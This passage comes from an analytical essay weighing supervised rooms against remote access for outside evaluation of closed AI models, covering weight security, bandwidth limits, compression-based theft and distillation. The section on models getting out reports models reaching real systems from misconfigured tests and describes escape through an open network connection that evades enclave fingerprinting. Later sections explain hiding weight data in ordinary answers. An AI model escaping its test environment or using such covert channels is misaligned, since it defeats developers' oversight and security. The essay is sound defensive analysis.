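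It makes developers responsible for all the technical controls and has them share most of the others with evaluators. This suits small evaluators, who could not afford to build an enclave. But it also means an evaluator can't get deeper access until the developer chooses to invest in it.

### How developers guard the weights

A remote service for researchers also has to fit the developer's existing defences. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should withstand:

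- Level 1 is for amateurs.
- Level 2 is for professional hackers looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 is for organised criminals and insiders.
- Level 4 is for routine operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5 is for those states' highest-priority operations.

RAND recommended keeping model weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting who can access the weights, and strengthening the interfaces to them. A remote research service adds another interface and more users, so it can lower a developer's security level if it is badly designed. It should still be safer than giving each evaluator a copy, because every copy would need the same protection. RAND's security levels date from 2024, and AI tools may since have made some attacks possible for people with fewer resources than RAND assumed.

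In 2025 Anthropic announced that it also limits outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while its answers are short text. If the connection can carry only a little more than normal traffic, a thief has to copy the weights slowly, which gives the company time to notice.

A bandwidth limit has little effect on a researcher who only needs text and probabilities, but it can rule out exporting activations in bulk. For each token it processes, Llama 3.1 405B produces a list of 16,384 numbers at each of its 126 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 4 megabytes, compared with a few bytes for the token itself. Saving these activations for 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, would take as much space as the model's weights.

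A developer with a bandwidth limit would therefore have good reason to make researchers run their analysis where the model is hosted and export only the results. This would also make theft easier to spot, because a transfer of several gigabytes would stand out when most researchers were exporting a few tables.

### When the model under test gets out

These controls are mostly designed to guard against people. The RUSI report explicitly focused on human actions, though it noted that model misbehaviour could add to the risk. This gap soon became important, both because of the Hugging Face attack and because Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had reached real systems from misconfigured evaluations.

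An enclave would not necessarily prevent this. Trask and colleagues speculated that if a model altered its test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the test would stop immediately. That might work if the model changed the software the fingerprint covers. But a model that escaped through a network connection someone had left open would not need to change any software, so the fingerprint would still match.

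A service that hosts a closed model therefore has to block the model's routes out as well as the researcher's. This is fairly easy for a study of activations, because the model only processes prompts and doesn't need tools or an internet connection. It is much harder for a test of hacking ability, because the model needs a network to attack. The evaluator can simulate one, but someone has to confirm before the test that it has no connection to the real internet.

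## What a supervised room adds, for data and for weights

Much of a safe room's security comes from the servers behind it, and a remote desktop can use the same servers. The room adds control over who is at the screen and what they bring with them. The value of that control depends on how much material a thief must take for it to be useful, which can be very little for personal records but is enormous for model weights.

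### Nine threats compared

The table compares a well-run room with a well-run remote desktop. The room has an identity check at the door, a search for phones, staff who watch, and a terminal that belongs to the service. The remote desktop has two-factor login and a laptop that the researcher's employer maintains. In both, the server blocks downloads and someone checks every output. Many real services fall short of this. SafePod coordinators, for example, don't appear to search anyone.

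| Threat | Supervised room | Remote desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Onlooker | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Photograph of the screen | Stops it, if the search finds the phone | Does not stop it |
| Another person at the keyboard | Stops it | Partly, because the login shows only who started the session |
| Coercion | Partly, because the researcher can still repeat what she remembers | Does not stop it |
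| Infected computer | Mostly stops it, because the researcher can't install anything on the terminal | Partly, because the employer's maintenance makes infection less likely |
| Stolen login | Stops it | Mostly stops it, through the second factor |
| Bulk copying over the network | Stops it, through controls on the server | Stops it, through the same controls |
| Leakage through approved outputs | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
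| Dishonest administrator | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

The room is clearly better against the first five threats, which all concern the researcher's surroundings or her computer. Ritchie found no reported risks to confidentiality from home working, but his paper doesn't discuss photographs, coercion or infected computers. His finding is therefore weak evidence about three of the threats for which a room helps most.

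A supervised room only partly protects against coercion. An official can't watch the researcher's screen there, as he could in her home, but he can still tell her to look up one person and report back. He gets only what she can remember, which is enough to reveal a diagnosis but not to copy a large table.

The two arrangements differ less on stolen logins. Tlaie and Farrell list phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password, among the threats to remote evaluations of AI models, along with evaluators leaving their login details where others can find them. A thief with a stolen password would still have to turn up in person to use it in a safe room, or get the second factor, such as a code from the evaluator's phone, to use it on a remote desktop. The second factor is harder to get than a password, but not impossible.

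Neither arrangement protects against a dishonest administrator, who can reach the servers without using the researcher's screen. Tlaie and Farrell point out that a contractor with a grudge needs a strong motive but very few resources. A service can keep logs that administrators can't edit and require two people to approve sensitive changes. An enclave would also stop administrators from reading the data or weights in memory, if the hardware works as intended.

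An administrator may not need the network to take weights out. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so the server room is the one that most needs guards. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on the laptops of developers' own researchers, but expected companies to move them into data centres. A supervised room for visitors would not protect the copies on those laptops.

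### How long a leak takes

The next table compares a medium-sized set of personal records with a large AI model. The sizes and speeds are illustrative, not measurements from any service.

| | Personal records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 500,000 people with 100 two-byte values each | One trillion one-byte parameters |
| Total size | 100 MB | 1 TB |
| Time to copy at 1 MB a second | 100 seconds | 11.6 days |
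| Time to copy at 10 kB a second | 2.8 hours | 3.2 years |
| Screens needed at 5 kB a screen | 20,000 | 200 million |

Someone who photographed a new screen every five seconds would need about 28 hours for the records and nearly 32 years for the weights.

A thief seldom needs all the records, however. One person's record takes up 200 bytes, so one screen shows 25 people, and a photograph of it may be a serious breach. Even at 10 kB a second, sending one record takes a fiftieth of a second. No network limit could prevent this and still allow useful work.

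Part of a model is less useful to a thief than part of a dataset. A tenth of the records would still give him data on 50,000 people, but he couldn't run a model with only a tenth of its weights, because each layer needs the results of the one before. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) also assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one.

The room's protection against cameras therefore matters much less for weights than for personal records, and a limit on network traffic matters much more. Anthropic limits bandwidth for this reason. A research service could work within a tight limit. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kB, so a connection of 10 kB a second could carry 100 such answers a minute.

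How long it takes to steal a model's weights also affects what they are worth to the thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, those that take days or weeks, and those that take months or years. In the slowest leaks, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

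The limit has to apply to the whole service. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. The same problem arises with user accounts. If a developer allows each of 100 researchers 10 kB a second, the total is 1 MB a second, and someone who controlled all the accounts could copy the model in 11.6 days, compared with 3.2 years through one account.

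The figure of 200 million screens is also based on displaying the weights as readable numbers. A program could display them as a dense pattern, somewhat like a QR code, for a device to record. If each screen held 100 times as much data, the weights would fill 2 million screens, which would take 2.3 days to record at ten screens a second. A remote desktop needs a fairly fast connection to send a constantly changing picture, which makes it a poor way to give someone access to raw weights. A research interface that returns only text and approved numbers avoids this problem. If a researcher must display the weights, a supervised room with a locked monitor cable would add useful protection.

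### Compression and hidden traffic

The leak times also assume that the thief copies the weights at full size. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress them much more than a company normally would, because he doesn't need to run the compressed version and can restore the model afterwards with some extra training. They estimate that this could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller and shorten a theft from months to days.

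Those ratios are relative to two-byte parameters, so they would be about 8 to 50 for the one-byte model in the table. At 10 kB a second, the theft would then take 23 days to five months instead of 3.2 years. At 1 MB a second, it would take 5.6 hours to a day and a half. Compression could therefore let a slow leak finish before the company responds.

The evidence is weaker for large models, which are the ones most worth stealing. Brown and colleagues fully tested two small open models. After they compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to just over one bit per parameter and retrained it, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to about one and a half bits per parameter, dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, but they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They also found signs that larger models compress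 better, but did not fully test whether those models still worked afterwards. A cautious developer should still plan for substantial compression, because the extra training costs very little compared with training a model from scratch.

A thief who controls a server that runs the model for the public could also hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, which an accomplice with a normal account would collect. Public services can send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, so strictly limiting how much data researchers can take out would achieve little if the same weights were also on servers with a much faster public connection.

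Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a server's answers on a separate, trusted machine. The trusted machine repeats the calculation with the same random settings and measures how likely the model was to choose each word. Data hidden in the answers makes some of these choices improbable. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, they cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 per cent. By their estimate, a thief would then need more than 200 days to steal a one-terabyte model, instead of about one day. Compressing the model sixteenfold would cut this to under two weeks, so the check is useful alongside other controls but not enough by itself.

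Developers can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on language models can compress some text to about a tenth of its size. A developer that compressed its answers this way could send them through a tenth of the bandwidth, so a theft would take ten times as long. This would offset some of the thief's advantage, but each answer would need extra computation.

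A hidden mark in the weights can help trace them if they are stolen. Brown and colleagues embedded a code recording the time and place of a copy. The code took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, though they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Like UK Biobank's matching of leaked files to projects, such a mark could show which copy leaked but would not recover it.

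### Secrets short enough to remember

The argument from size applies only to the weights, and outside researchers may also see valuable information that is much smaller. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, but thinks companies can substantially reduce the risk.

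A supervised room would prevent photographs of a design document, but a specialist who understood the document could remember its main idea. Withholding the document is better protection, and Anthropic takes this approach with its architecture. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for this kind of loss because it could help a competitor rebuild the model's abilities without copying its weights. Developers should therefore not assume that training records are a harmless substitute for access to the model.

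Dangerous answers are also short. If an evaluator tests a version of a model without safeguards, two pages of instructions for a cyberattack might be only 6 kB and could be sent out in less than a second. Fine-tuning creates the same problem, because a researcher could train her copy to give such answers without moving the weights. The network limit wouldn't stop the text from getting out in either case, but a room without phones would help. Either person might still remember the one step an expert needed, but probably not pages of exact detail.

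Even a very small amount of information from a strong model can be useful. Rinberg and colleagues let a small model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. On the easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed and the larger model had solved. When the small model answered its own questions, it still solved 19 to 67 per cent, so much of the gain came from the extra attempts. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence about how much ten answers convey, but it is a reason not to assume that a tiny output is harmless.

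A competitor can also train another model on a model's ordinary answers, which is called distillation. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distilled model is usually worse than the original, but making one does not require stealing any weights.

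A connection of 10 kB a second carries 864 MB a day, or about 144 million words, so a limit designed to protect weights would still let out plenty of text for distillation. Developers need separate limits on how many questions each researcher can ask, and someone has to check the questions for unusual patterns. A supervised room would slow down someone who had to type each question, but not an evaluator with a legitimate need to run thousands of automated tests.

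These cases suggest that it is more useful to distinguish secrets by how much must be taken than by whether they are data or weights. A room is most valuable for secrets that fit on a screen, such as a patient's diagnosis, a design idea or instructions for an attack, while a network limit is most valuable for secrets that are useful only in bulk.

### State-backed thieves and permanent harm

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the 2024 RAND report that the company's chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. A supervised room for visitors would block only a few of them. A state that couldn't send a spy posing as an evaluator could still bribe an administrator, tamper with hardware or break into the developer's network.

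Developers may have more basic work to do first. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching only the third of RAND's five security levels, which covers protection against organised criminals and insiders. It suggests that developers could introduce the controls within six to 12 months. A company that built a room for evaluators before completing this work would probably be misspending its money.

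The case for a room is stronger if the state has already recruited the researcher. Arenas and colleagues reserved their most secure rooms for this situation. Staff could stop her from attaching a recording device to the monitor, and they might notice if she behaved strangely. They would be less likely to notice if she ran a plausible experiment designed to reveal something about the model.

Nobody can recall stolen weights, which is another reason for extra caution. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cause $10 billion of harm and a room would reduce the chance of one during an evaluation from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. The room would then prevent an average of $1 million of harm per evaluation, far more than flights and hotels would cost.

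This calculation depends entirely on the reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. If a network limit and a restricted interface have already made theft during an evaluation very unlikely, the room can't reduce the chance by much. The developer might prevent more harm by spending the same million dollars on checking its administrators. Permanent harm is a reason to spend more on security in general, but not necessarily on a room.

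The harm from a single exposed record is as hard to undo as the harm from a stolen model, though it is usually much smaller.

### A network of accredited rooms

For most research on closed models, a remote interface with tight limits should give adequate protection. Developers may still need to require a supervised room for the deepest access, such as reading or editing raw weights or studying confidential design records. They could invite researchers to their own offices, but a shared network of rooms would be more convenient for people who live far away.

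Rooms for access to model weights could follow the example of the SafePods and the rooms of the International Data Access Network. A university or a government AI institute could look after the room, while each developer installed its own terminal and kept the weights on its own servers. An evaluator could then test two companies' models on the same day without flying to San Francisco, though she would probably have to run the tests separately.

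This would also make the developers' networks easier to defend. A company that offered its deepest access from only four rooms could refuse connections from everywhere else. It could connect each room by a private line with a low limit on traffic, and the host's staff could check who was at the terminal.

Evaluators who want to keep their test questions secret would still need an enclave or a similar system, because the terminal would belong to the developer even if it were in someone else's building.

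Getting several companies to accept the same room would be difficult. SafePods work because one accreditation covers every booth, but Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to advanced models. A room with terminals for several leading developers would also be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

Governments might object too. Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation unfeasible mainly because no international body can oversee it the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. States may see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty or suspect them of spying. Tlaie and Farrell suggested voluntary visits in the meantime. Rooms in friendly countries would fit that approach because each developer could choose which hosts to trust, although showing raw weights in a foreign room might raise export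 questions.

The network could be quite small. If each evaluation took four weeks, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed for most kinds of access, one desk could host about 12 evaluations a year and six desks about 72. That might be enough for specialist evaluators working on the most sensitive questions, but not for the wider academic field. If developers required a room for all white-box research, they would recreate the queues and travel that made remote access attractive to statistical services.

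A trial in two or three rooms would be a sensible start, provided that developers used them only for work that exposes raw weights, confidential designs or dangerous answers. Dangerous answers alone should not always require a room, since OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, presumably without the model's usual safeguards. A developer that allows one evaluator to test this way should be able to explain why another has to travel.
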